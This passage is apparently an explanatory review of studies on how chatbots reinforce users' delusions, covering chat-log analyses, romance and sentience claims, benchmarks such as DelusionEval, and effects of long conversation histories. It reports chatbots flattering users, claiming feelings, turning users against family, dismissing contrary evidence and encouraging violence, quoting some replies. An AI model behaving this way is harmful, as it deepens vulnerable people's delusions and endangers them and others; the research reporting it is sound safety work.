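A sceptic could say that the chatbot only echoes the user, who would have continued the same way whatever it wrote. Mehta and colleagues turned this objection into a rival model by removing the pathway from chatbot to user. The rival model therefore has three fewer parameters: the pathway's average strength, its variation between users and its rate of decay.

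A likelihood-ratio test of the two models, which measures how much better the fuller one fits the data, gave a result of 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, one for each removed parameter. If the pathway made no difference, a value above about 16 would occur only once in a thousand tests. The chatbot's messages therefore help predict what users write next.

But the difference is spread over about 181,000 user messages, and a sample that large can make a small improvement look enormous. On average, the fuller model gives each message's actual label a probability only about 0.8% higher, in relative terms, than the one-way model does. Knowing what the chatbot has just written helps a little in predicting the user's next message, but that message depends mostly on other factors.

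### The chatbot's influence on itself

The largest accumulated effect in these conversations was that of the chatbot's messages on its own later ones. The effect of each delusional message fades slowly, so it adds to the effects of those that follow. If both sides wrote only delusional messages for a long time, the chatbot's own messages would add 3.95 to the log-odds of its next message being delusional, and the user's messages would add 1.61.

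In an earlier version of the paper, which has almost the same estimates for this pathway, the chatbot's self-influence added an average of 1.08 to its log-odds of a delusional reply across the real conversations. The other three pathways added between 0.25 and 0.39 on average. For about a quarter of messages, the chatbot's self-influence was strong enough to multiply the odds of another delusional reply by more than seven. The user's self-influence reached that level for less than 3%.

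Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push has stopped. Sycophancy alone would not explain this behavior, since the chatbot is then staying consistent with its own earlier replies more than agreeing with the user. The researchers argue that developers should test whether a model can recover after it has endorsed a delusion. Most tests check only how a model responds to a deluded user.

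Some of the chatbot's apparent influence on itself may instead come from users who deliberately kept a persona going. One participant described by Moore and colleagues had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into several conversations. Instructions like these could make every reply in a conversation delusional, even if no reply affected the next. The statistical model has no separate term for such instructions, so it would probably count some of their effect as an effect of the chatbot's earlier replies.

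### What the estimates cannot settle

For all four pathways, the method tests whether earlier messages help predict later ones, a relationship called Granger causality. Earlier messages can do this without causing the later ones. If a man is becoming manic over the course of a night, for example, his messages and the chatbot's replies may both grow stranger, and each will help predict the other. Mehta and colleagues say that their estimates are not definitive evidence of cause.

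All 19 users had reportedly been harmed by their experience with a chatbot. The same pathways might be much weaker in the logs of people who raised an odd idea and let it go, or they might be just as strong and do no harm. There is no way to tell which from this study.

The program's labels are also imperfect. Human raters agreed with about two-thirds of its "delusional" labels on user messages and three-quarters of those on chatbot messages, and the raters often disagreed among themselves. The program judged each message using the three before it as context. This helps with replies like "yes, exactly", but if the chatbot's previous message was delusional, the program could mark a user's harmless reply as delusional too, making it look as if the chatbot had influenced the user.

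The largest estimate in the table is also the least certain. The earlier version of the paper put the strength of the user-to-chatbot pathway at 2.57 instead of 5.68, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.16 to 8.31, which includes zero. The revised paper fits the model with a more accurate approximation, and the other three strengths hardly changed. On the earlier figures, the user's effect on the chatbot's next message was about 0.59, barely more than the 0.53 in the other direction. The claim that users have the stronger immediate effect therefore depends heavily on the revised estimate.

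Researchers can more directly test the two pathways that lead to the chatbot, because they can edit a saved conversation and send it to a model again. If they replace one agreeing reply with a correction and the model's later replies improve, the agreement was a cause. *DelusionEval* (2026) already feeds models 589 histories from real conversations and measures how they respond. Researchers could not ethically run the matching experiment on people, because it would mean trying to make them deluded. A trial could instead give some users a chatbot that questions strange beliefs earlier and the rest the ordinary version, but it would need a great many users to detect an effect because such delusions are rare.

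## What romance and friendship do to the chatbot's replies

Chail, Soelberg and Gavalas all had something like a romance with a chatbot. Treating a chatbot as a partner could make it even less likely to disagree, and could make its agreement matter more to the user. But a false belief can also grow without affection between user and chatbot. Jane Doe's former boyfriend treated ChatGPT as a scientific colleague, and the people who tried Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle had used their chatbot for about five minutes.

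Suppose the man with suspicions about his uncle has been calling the chatbot his best friend for a month, and it has been calling him the same. He writes, "Everyone says I'm imagining it. You believe me, don't you?" In a new conversation, the model would quite likely reply with caution. Here it is continuing a month of loyal messages, and "Of course I believe you" fits them better than "I can't tell from what you've told me."

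The reply might go on, "It hurts me when they talk to you like that." He may then feel he should protect the chatbot's feelings. If it adds that nobody else listens to him the way it does, his sister's doubts will count for less with him. If the software saves a note that the two are best friends, the chatbot will treat him as its best friend from the start of the next conversation.

Researchers have found that chatbots return affection, claim to have feelings and tell users that nobody else understands them. But it is mostly an inference that such replies make a chatbot less likely to correct a delusion or make a user more willing to hurt someone.

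### Nineteen people's chat logs

Most of the measurements come from 19 users whose messages Moore and colleagues analysed. The researchers recruited them between September 2025 and January 2026 through public announcements, word of mouth and the Human Line Project, a support group. Each user, or a relative, had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The sample therefore can't show how often attachment to a chatbot ends in harm.

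The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. After reading them, the researchers settled on 28 codes, yes-or-no labels such as "the chatbot expresses romantic interest". A Gemini model then applied the codes to every message. To check its labels, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.566 between the model and the human majority, and 0.613 among the humans.

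Agreement varied widely between the codes behind these averages. The model's labels agreed closely with the human raters' on whether a chatbot was expressing romantic interest (0.90) or claiming to be sentient (0.89). On whether a chatbot was expressing friendship, they agreed hardly more than chance would predict (0.03), and the human raters barely agreed among themselves (0.11). Each figure is based on only 20 messages, but the study is still much better evidence about romance than about friendship. This difference makes sense, because it is easier to recognise "I love you" than to decide when a cheerful tone counts as friendship.

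### A devoted character

All 19 users expressed romantic interest in a chatbot at least once, and 15 did so in five or more messages. Few seem to have sought a partner. One fell in love with a recurring character while writing a screenplay. Another started by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the characters the chatbot played.

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) heard similar stories when they interviewed nine users for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. The users often began with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration, and some formed romantic attachments they hadn't intended. The interviews add detail but aren't independent confirmation, because many of the interviewees also gave their logs to Moore and colleagues.

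The chatbots usually went along with the romance. Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times likelier to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times likelier to claim or imply that it was sentient. These multiples are ratios of odds, so the probabilities rise by smaller factors. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in about 21% of all their messages, so by the study's method, the chance of at least one such message in any three is 1 − 0.79³, or about 51%. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that chance to 89%. For claims of sentience, the same calculation gives a rise from about 56% to 83%. Part of that rise follows from the codebook's definition, which counts "I love you" as a claim of sentience.

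The ratios also don't show that the user's message prompted the reply. They compare what follows a romantic message with the average for all 19 users, and romantic messages were spread very unevenly among those users. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 21% of their messages overall but only 9% when each user counts equally, so much of it must come from the users with the longest logs. If one user's chatbot were romantic all day and another's never were, nearly every romantic message would come just before another one, even if neither side was responding to the other.

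It is less clear how playing a devoted character affects a chatbot's tendency to disagree with the user. A model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, and in these same logs Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's earlier delusional messages helped predict its later ones. A loving persona probably persists in the same way. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which models trained to sound warmer became more sycophantic and less reliable. But training a model to be warm is different from a user coaxing an ordinary model into a romance, and the chat-log study did not measure whether chatbots corrected users less often after the conversation turned romantic.

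In the three messages after a romantic one, users voiced delusions only about half as often as usual. They seem to have talked about love and about their theories of physics at different times. If a bond with the chatbot strengthens a delusion, it probably does so over more than three messages.

### Longer conversations

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as it did after other messages. When a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. These differences suggest but do not prove that romance keeps people talking.

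The method can't establish that romance prolongs conversations. Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations, such as halfway through. But at that point a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left and one of 100 has only 50, so any topic that comes up mainly in long conversations will seem to prolong them. Romance could keep a user typing, or a longer conversation could give romance more time to develop. Moore and colleagues accept that the influence could run either way.

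A companion chatbot's replies may keep a user in a conversation longer. Moore and colleagues cite research by De Freitas and colleagues, who found that companion apps use emotional manipulation when people try to end a conversation. Long conversations, whatever the reason for their length, can make a delusion worse because more replies can reinforce the belief and the user often loses sleep.

### Someone to protect

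In all but one of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. On average, it did so in 21.2% of its messages. To a user who believes the chatbot is sentient, closing the app means abandoning somebody, and a software update could mean that somebody's death.

Many of the users worried that their "conscious" chatbot would be erased. One told the chatbot that they would stop paying "the corporation that keeps you enslaved". Another came to believe that the chatbot was being tormented. When this user showed it articles and opinions from people they knew that suggested otherwise, the chatbot dismissed them. It then persuaded the user to adopt a persecutory belief that they were in danger too, because they had discovered something that others had worked hard to suppress.

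No one knows how often sentience claims lead to beliefs like this. The researchers inferred the connection from the transcripts, in which fears of erasure appeared to fuel delusions about AI companies. They didn't test whether users who heard fewer such claims would have been less afraid or less angry.

The bond can also survive the discovery that the chatbot was wrong. One participant had decided that the chatbot was "just an AI" but still wondered whether it had lied without knowing it. They wrote that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". Similarly, Chail still expected to meet his chatbot after death, even after it told him it was a robot. Accurately explaining what the chatbot is may do little for someone who feels they owe it loyalty.

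Several users worked hard to keep the same companion from one conversation to the next. One invented a greeting that served as a password, to check that the chatbot was still the same companion. The user who pasted a personality message into new chats wanted much the same thing. Stored memory could do much of this automatically, by supplying a pet name or a shared history before the user types anything. This is an inference from how the software works, because Moore and colleagues did not measure the effect of memory. But the users' efforts show how much some of them wanted this continuity, and how readily a chatbot resumes a role described in its context.

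### Turning the user against other people

Chatbots also told users that they shared a connection nobody else could match. Seventeen of the 19 users received at least five such messages, and these claims made up 7.7% of chatbots' messages on average. One chatbot promised to keep speaking the truth to the user "even if no one else listens".

A claim like this can lead a user to treat a relative's concern as evidence against that relative. 404 Media describes a test in which researchers simulated a deluded user who wanted to write to his family. One chatbot warned that his family would see a "mental breakdown" and might try to medicate him, and added, "It would threaten us." The word "us" puts the user and the chatbot on one side and his family on the other. GPT-5.2 declined to present the delusion as true and offered to help him write that his thoughts had felt intense and he had been questioning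 reality.

The test shows what a chatbot can write, but real users might ignore it. The best evidence that agreeable replies affect people's relationships comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The version they published in *Science* in March 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people, again using both imagined and real conflicts. The researchers randomly chose which participants got a sycophantic chatbot.

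A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. The effect did not depend on their being lonely, deluded or in love. People also wanted to use the chatbot again, so the effect could accumulate and harm their relationships, but the experiments did not follow them long enough to test this.

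The comparison may somewhat overstate the effect of flattery. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, researchers had told the other chatbot in the imagined conflicts to be polite but critical of the user. Some of the difference could come from that criticism, which might have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without a chatbot.

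The stakes in these conflicts were low, but the man with the uncle would face a similar choice. After his sister tells him he is imagining things, he could call her back or tell the chatbot about the argument, and the chatbot would tell him he was right.

### When users wrote about hurting someone

The Gemini model flagged 133 messages in which a user seemed to want to harm another person. Two of the researchers read all 133 and confirmed 82. They did the same for messages about suicide or self-harm and confirmed 69 of 81. The table compares what the chatbots wrote next. A reply could count in more than one row.

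| What the chatbot did | After messages about suicide or self-harm | After messages about violence |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The preprint is inconsistent about the last figure. It gives a third in the introduction and 33.3% in a chart, but 17% in the main text. Moore and colleagues' online summary, which cites the version published at the FAccT conference in 2026, gives 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement. The 17% is almost certainly the discouragement figure, rounded and put in the wrong sentence.

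Moore and colleagues note that talking about thoughts of harming others can help patients, so a chatbot isn't wrong to acknowledge those feelings. But it should then tell the user not to act on them, and the chatbots often didn't.

The chatbots discouraged self-harm more than three times as often as violence, an imbalance that also appears in Chail's messages. A loving persona could explain it here too, but a more ordinary explanation is that companies have put more work into training models to recognise suicidal users. The published percentages combine users who were in a romance with those who weren't, so they can't show which explanation is better.

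The percentages are also rough. Only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages, so the results may largely describe those two people. Futurism's *Crunching Numbers* reports that Moore called such conversations "edge cases" within the group.

People checked the users' messages, but only the Gemini model judged the chatbots' replies. In a test of ten replies that the model had labelled as encouraging or facilitating violence, a majority of the human reviewers agreed with the label for only three. The model did equally badly with replies that discouraged violence. If the same error rate applied here, the true figures would be nearer 10% for encouragement and 5% for discouragement. The labels may be more reliable when the user has just made a threat, but the claim that chatbots encouraged violence "in a third of cases" is much less certain than it sounds.

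#### The man who wanted revenge

One exchange combined romance, a belief in AI sentience and a threat of violence. A user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend told the chatbot that he would find a way to kill people at the company or die trying.

The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect the girlfriend. It wrote that if he still wanted to "burn them" after that, he should do it "with her beside you". It did not tell him that she had been a program, or that killing people was wrong.

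When the chatbot suggested waiting, it accepted that she had been alive, that the company had killed her and that revenge could be right. It also gave her a part in the revenge. The suggestion could be mistaken for restraint because it put off the attack, but it supported the belief that she was sentient, on which the motive for revenge depended.

The case seems to match the researchers' summary of a participant who loved a chatbot, believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against AIs and felt obliged to kill its employees. That person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The codebook's example of a reply that facilitates violence includes the words "You should want blood", and Tong and colleagues quote the same words from a press account of a user who wanted revenge. The chat log and the press account therefore probably describe the same man and should count as one case.

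### Attachment among ordinary users

The 19 users came to the researchers because something had gone wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and rate each relevant one, from none to severe, for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The models also rated four conditions that might make such distortion more likely, including attachment to the chatbot and deference to it as an authority.

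Severe attachment, expressed in statements like "I don't know who I am without you", appeared in about one conversation in 1,200, according to The Decoder, and severe deference in about one in 3,900. These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 83,000 with severe attachment at that rate. People might also become attached more often to a companion app, which encourages attachment, than to Claude.

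Conversations in which users were more attached to the chatbot generally had more potential for distortion. But attachment and deference were linked most strongly to how users responded. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, they were the conditions most closely associated with signs that the user had adopted a false belief or had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. This suggests that a bond with the chatbot may affect how users respond to its replies as much as it affects the replies themselves. For example, a user who is attached to the chatbot might change the locks after it writes "He is watching you", while a user without that bond might get the same reply and do nothing.

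Deference usually had little to do with romance. When Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 conversations by the authority the user gave the chatbot, the most common role was an expert, mentor or adviser, and the least common were parents and partners. This pattern fits Doe's former boyfriend, who let ChatGPT score his sanity, better than Chail. Some users did call Claude "Master" and ask permission for everyday decisions, but the label was also wrongly applied to people who wanted Claude to call them "Master", and even to comments in computer code.

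In some conversations, users had suspicions much like the man's about his uncle. They went from an initial doubt to elaborate stories of surveillance by relatives, colleagues or spies, often over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and users asked, "am I crazy?" Across all the conversations that distorted beliefs, the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, which a chatbot can't know, since it has usually heard only one side.

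The study can't show how Claude replies to a violent plan, because the researchers screened out conversations in which users showed malicious intent. They also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a bond that developed over several weeks. The findings are correlations, and a crisis may itself make a person more attached to a chatbot, more easily misled and more likely to act rashly.

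### Attached users may already be more unwell

The main objection to blaming the relationship is that people who fall in love with a chatbot may be lonelier and more unwell to begin with, and may write far more messages. More messages mean more chances for something alarming to appear, even if the bond has no effect.

Good evidence supports parts of this. In Buck and Maheux's survey, young adults at elevated risk of psychosis were more likely to treat a chatbot as a friend or partner. In the chat logs, romance was concentrated among the heaviest users, and two people supplied 48% of all the messages. In Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore describes the danger as one for "a user who is primed for delusion".

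But the user's condition can't explain everything about the replies. *DelusionEval* replayed parts of these logs to newer models, and the share of replies that affirmed a relationship ranged from 7.1% to 53.4% across models. Every model received the same messages from the same users, so the difference must come from the models. Cheng and colleagues also avoided the problem in their experiments by choosing at random who got the sycophantic chatbot, so the two groups should have been about equally lonely or unwell.

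Neither result isolates the effect of the relationship. Researchers could isolate it by writing two chat histories of equal length, one affectionate and one about recipes, and ending both with the same message about the uncle. If the model corrected the man less often after the affectionate history, neither his illness nor the length of the conversation could explain the difference. Researchers could then add a claim of sentience or a remembered pet name to measure the effect of each.

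Even if the objection were largely right, the replies could still do harm, because a chatbot that agrees most with its most attached users will often be agreeing with the people least able to doubt it.

### When a chatbot's company helps

Many people find talking to a chatbot comforting, and some may benefit. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms fell significantly more among those who used it than among those on a waiting list. Moore and colleagues also cite a study in which people had trouble telling a chatbot's replies from a therapist's, and rated the chatbot's as more empathetic.

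The Therabot trial is only indirect evidence about companionship, because researchers built Therabot to treat people rather than to simulate a romantic partner. The comparison group was on a waiting list and received no attention, so the trial can't show how the chatbot would compare with a human who listened for the same number of hours. A reply can also be very empathetic without correcting anything.

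The evidence on loneliness is mixed. Some of the Danish psychiatric patients seemed to feel less lonely when they used chatbots, while Zhao and colleagues found that people became less lonely when they stopped using AI. Both results could be right, since a chatbot might help a person who has nobody to talk to that evening but keep another person from calling a friend.

The benefit may even come from the same bond as the harm. At Windsor, Chail remembered the message that his purpose was to live. He might not have remembered it for two weeks if he had read it on a crisis-line leaflet.

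## How long histories and delusional framing weaken safe responses

A man could write "He has to be stopped" about his uncle on his first evening with a chatbot, or after six weeks of the chatbot agreeing with him. Researchers can't tell from a chat log how the chatbot would have replied without those six weeks, because the log contains only the reply he got. They can test this by sending the same message after different conversation histories.

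A long history could weaken a safe response through its length alone, if a model's safety training has less effect as the conversation grows. The chatbot's earlier agreement with the user or its relationship with them could also weaken the response. In real conversations, length, agreement and the relationship usually grow together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters.

### Replaying real conversations

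The most realistic test so far is *DelusionEval*, which uses chat logs from 18 people, which Moore and colleagues had collected. The researchers cut the logs into windows of up to 20 messages and kept 589 that clearly showed at least one of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging violence.

They replay a window by sending a newer model the text through the user's first message and recording its reply. They then discard that reply and send the original text through the user's second message, including the original chatbot's answer to the first. A window with ten user messages therefore yields ten replies, and every model responds to the same text. But each model also continues a conversation partly written by another chatbot, usually GPT-4o.

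GPT-5.1 then scores each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour that the window illustrates. The model's final score is the share of its replies that reach a cutoff, which is 7 for endorsing a delusion and 5 for facilitating violence. In earlier checks, GPT-5.1's labels matched those of most human raters about 80% of the time.

The researchers deliberately chose bad conversations, so almost any model will look better than the original chatbot. In the original conversation windows, 86.2% of replies were delusional. When they replayed the same windows to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, 50.3% were delusional. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring progress since the original conversations.

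### Adding hundreds of earlier messages

The researchers tested the effect of a longer history only on GPT-5.4, adding up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each window. The share of its replies in the relevant windows that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% with no added messages to 41.1% with 350. It also discouraged violence less often as the history grew.

The increase in the failure rates is more informative than the rates themselves, which overstate the problem because a user who mentions suicide in one message may ask about something else in the next. The researchers picked these windows because the original chatbot had discouraged self-harm in them, and even there only 28.0% of its replies did so.

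Some of the increase could come from a change in the sample. The baseline included windows from early in conversations, but the researchers left these out of the 350-message test because they didn't have enough messages before them. The remaining windows came from at least 350 messages into a conversation, when users may have been more unwell. The self-harm windows also came from only six people.

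A regression separates the length of the history from the chatbot's earlier behaviour:

chance of the behaviour = α + β₁ × (added messages ÷ 100) + β₂ × (earlier share ÷ 0.1)

The earlier share is the proportion of the chatbot's previous messages that already showed the behaviour. β₁ is the effect of 100 more messages when that proportion stays the same. With 100 more messages, relational replies, such as declarations of love or friendship, became about 6 percentage points more common, delusional replies became about 4 points more common, and replies that discouraged harm became about 4 points less common. The effects on sycophancy and on facilitating harm were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

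If the effect builds up steadily, 350 messages would add about 21 percentage points to the share of relational replies, nearly tripling GPT-5.4's starting share of 11.1%.

GPT-5.4 was therefore not just copying how often the chatbot had done the same thing before. But the added messages came from the same troubled conversations, so they added more of the user's beliefs and more affection as well as length. The regression also adjusts only for earlier examples of the same behaviour. For example, its estimate of how often GPT-5.4 discourages violence accounts for how often the chatbot had discouraged violence before, but not for how often it had told the user that his enemies were real.

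### Histories that make some models safer

More history doesn't always make replies worse. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same long conversation. In it, a researcher played Lee, a depressed, withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and GPT-5 Instant wrote the chatbot's replies. By the end, the chatbot was calling itself Anima, claiming to be conscious and helping Lee keep a log of "glitches".

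The researchers sent each model 12 test messages with none of this history, with its first 50 turns, and with all 116 turns. In one message, Lee wants to stop taking his psychiatric medication, and in another he wants to cut off his family. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risk and safety, without knowing which model had written it.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with the full conversation. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, so its score had less room to rise.

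Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer with 50 turns of history, with Claude's safety score rising from 1.96 to 2.79 and GPT-5.2's from 1.71 to 2.71. GPT-5.2 had sometimes treated Lee's claims as philosophy or metaphor when it had no history. With the history, it quoted his own statements back to him as warning signs and apologised for the earlier replies, saying "I should have redirected much more firmly".

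Gemini often opposed a dangerous act while accepting the belief behind it. It urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers on the grounds that they protected his ability to catalogue glitches. That might keep him on his medication for a while, but it also affirms his belief in the glitches. If he later decided that the pills were hiding them, he would have a reason to stop taking the pills. The reply in 404 Media's report that set a user against his family was Gemini's answer to Lee.

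These results seem to conflict with *DelusionEval*, where GPT-5.4 got worse with more history. GPT-5.2, an earlier model from the same company, got better. The tests' different starting points may explain this. With no history, a model can't tell from one strange message whether the writer is in crisis or just interested in science fiction. The baseline in *DelusionEval* usually included several messages from a plainly delusional conversation. Perhaps the first few dozen messages help a careful model recognise the problem, but it becomes more likely to go along with the delusion over the next few hundred.

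Claude's scores fit this idea. Its safety score slipped to 2.47 with the full history, and in one reply it told Lee, "I'm not saying the awakening isn't real." But GPT-5.2 showed no such decline. Each model answered each message only once at each history length, so small differences may be chance. Nobody appears to have tested a single model with histories ranging from none to hundreds of messages.

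### The same distress with and without a delusion

A delusion can weaken safe responses even in a conversation of ordinary length. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of 16-turn conversations in which a user becomes increasingly distressed. In one conversation of each pair, the user also has a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot is a god.

The researchers used 40 published cases to create 30 fictional users and had a language model write their messages. In the last four turns, the user is in moderate distress and talks about self-harm, suicide or hurting someone else. Each pair of conversations shares its opening turns, then diverges because the simulated user reacts to the replies, so the two match less closely than in a replay, where every word stays the same. Another language model scored the replies, and its safety scores agreed well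 with those of human raters.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 went along with the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies. The other four models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Of these, Llama-3.3-70B went along with the delusion in 41% of replies, and the three smaller models did so in 53% to 61%.

The delusion also changed how often the models directed users toward help. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B did so at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion, but in 22% of those with one. Qwen3-30B's rate fell from 37% to 11%. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B instead directed users toward help more often when the users were deluded. Haiku did so in 67% of cases at the first mildly distressed message.

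Even the failing models could recognise distress when asked. The researchers had them rate the user's distress before replying, and in the last four turns they rated it as moderate for 88 to 99% of the delusional messages and 94 to 100% of the others. Aquilina and colleagues call this difference between noticing and acting a "recognition-intervention gap". But a model that can rate distress on request may not use that ability when it writes an ordinary reply.

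#### Comfort that accepts the delusion

Aquilina and colleagues use the term "collusive empathy" for comfort that accepts the false belief, such as telling the man with the uncle, "Of course you're frightened, with him watching you every night." Clinicians who treat psychosis try to avoid it.

When the open-weight models validated a deluded user's emotions, 73 to 81% of those replies also went along with the delusion or enabled harm. In conversations without delusions, the figure was 28 to 38%. Part of the difference arises because a reply can't go along with a delusion the user doesn't have.

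The researchers also found that longer runs of replies accepting the user's premises went with fewer referrals to help in delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44) and slightly more in the others (+0.26). This difference makes sense because accepting an ordinary premise, such as the user having lost a job, is harmless.

Aquilina and colleagues suggest that every delusional premise the chatbot leaves unchallenged adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder to object later. If it has treated the uncle's car as evidence for ten turns, recommending a doctor would contradict most of what it has written. But the correlation doesn't prove this, because models that readily accept delusional premises may seldom recommend help even on the first turn.

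None of the simulated users had a delusion of persecution, so the findings may not apply in the same way to someone who fears his uncle, or to a case like Soelberg's.

### Asking the model to assess the user first

In a second experiment, Aquilina and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing what the four open-weight models did before each reply. They compared an ordinary prompt with seven alternatives. Some had the model assess the user's distress or check for delusions, with or without writing itself a recommendation. Others had it write only a recommendation, summarise the conversation or follow fixed safety instructions.

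In conversations without a delusion, assessing distress first cut the odds that a reply would enable harm to 0.36 times their usual level. A delusion multiplied this ratio by 2.69, bringing it to 0.97, so assessing distress first made almost no difference. On this measure, the paper's abstract overstates the problem when it describes the approach as backfiring under delusional framing.

Checking for a delusion and then writing a recommendation was the only method that significantly reduced how often the models confirmed delusions. It may also have helped with referrals. Under the ordinary prompt, the odds that a model would direct a deluded user to help were 0.43 times those for a user without a delusion. With the check and recommendation, the ratio rose to about 0.71, although this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.098).

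Having the models write a recommendation without first assessing the user did not increase referrals. Having them summarise the conversation reduced the odds of a referral to 0.61 times the usual level. The summaries also seemed to make the models confirm delusions more often, perhaps because each summary repeated the delusion just before the reply.

The best method depends on the model detecting the delusion. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of ordinary ones. Qwen3-30B was much more accurate, yet under the ordinary prompt it was one of the worst at directing deluded users to help. This seems to be more because it doesn't check for delusions than because it can't recognise them.

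### Hints and open statements

A user may never state a belief or plan outright. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight pairs of scripted 12-turn conversations. Both scripts in a pair begin identically, but in one the user goes on to state the delusion and the harmful intention openly, while in the other the user only hints at the delusion and makes requests that sound harmless.

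Eight models confirmed delusions more when users hinted at them than when users stated them openly, averaging 1.07 compared with 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 2. They also recommended help about half as often when users hinted, 1.55 times per conversation compared with 2.89, out of a possible six. In one script, a user who wants to start a cult says only that they are planning a commune. One model listed isolating members from outsiders among the risky tactics that "work", and later drafted an agreement for members to pool their assets.

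The results suggest that many models respond more reliably to alarming words than to an alarming situation. But GPT-4o mini scored the replies without a scoring guide that the researchers had tested for reliability, and it may be worse at judging replies to subtle messages.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same slower script. Over 30 daily messages, a stressed and sleepless man grows more suspicious of technology and moves from odd experiences towards psychosis. Trained psychology students judged when each model began describing his experiences as a possible mental health problem.

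Claude Haiku 4.5 described the user's experiences as a possible illness on day 3 and told him to stop using the chatbot, which Sterna and colleagues considered premature. GPT-4o didn't describe them that way until day 22. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated him as unwell from day 21, but it never advised a break from the chatbot. It gave him a lot of emotional support and presented itself as his helper. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never described his experiences as a possible illness.

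Claude Sonnet 4 had been the safest of the eight models that Au Yeung and colleagues tested. The users in their tests move from loneliness to a harmful request in 12 turns, while the man in the 30-day script develops less obvious symptoms. A model can apparently handle the first situation well but miss the second. But each model went through the 30-day script only once, so a second run might have turned out differently.

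### Why newer and larger models are not always safer

In *DelusionEval*, 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies were delusional, compared with about 50% of GPT-4o's and 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This category covers metaphysical talk, false claims about the chatbot's sentience and abilities, and endorsement of delusions. GPT-5.4 scored 41.1% for metaphysical talk but 1.2% for endorsing a delusion. The share of replies that facilitated violence or self-harm ranged from zero for GPT-5.4 mini to 11.6% for Grok 4.20.

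The table shows four of the behaviours separately. Each figure is a percentage of the model's replies in the windows for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed romantic interest | Facilitated violence | Discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 50.0 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.2 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 0.7 | 51.0 |
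| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 20.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 58.2 | 13.2 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 4.6 | 14.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 14.9 | 20.6 |

GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 Turbo but endorsed delusions twice as often. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest nearly three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The violence figures are the least certain because those windows came from only a few users.

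Every model discouraged self-harm more often than violence, as did Chail's chatbot and those in the original logs. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of the relevant replies and violence in 51.0%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 47.4% and 16.0%. These newer models come from several companies, so the imbalance is not limited to Replika or GPT-4o.

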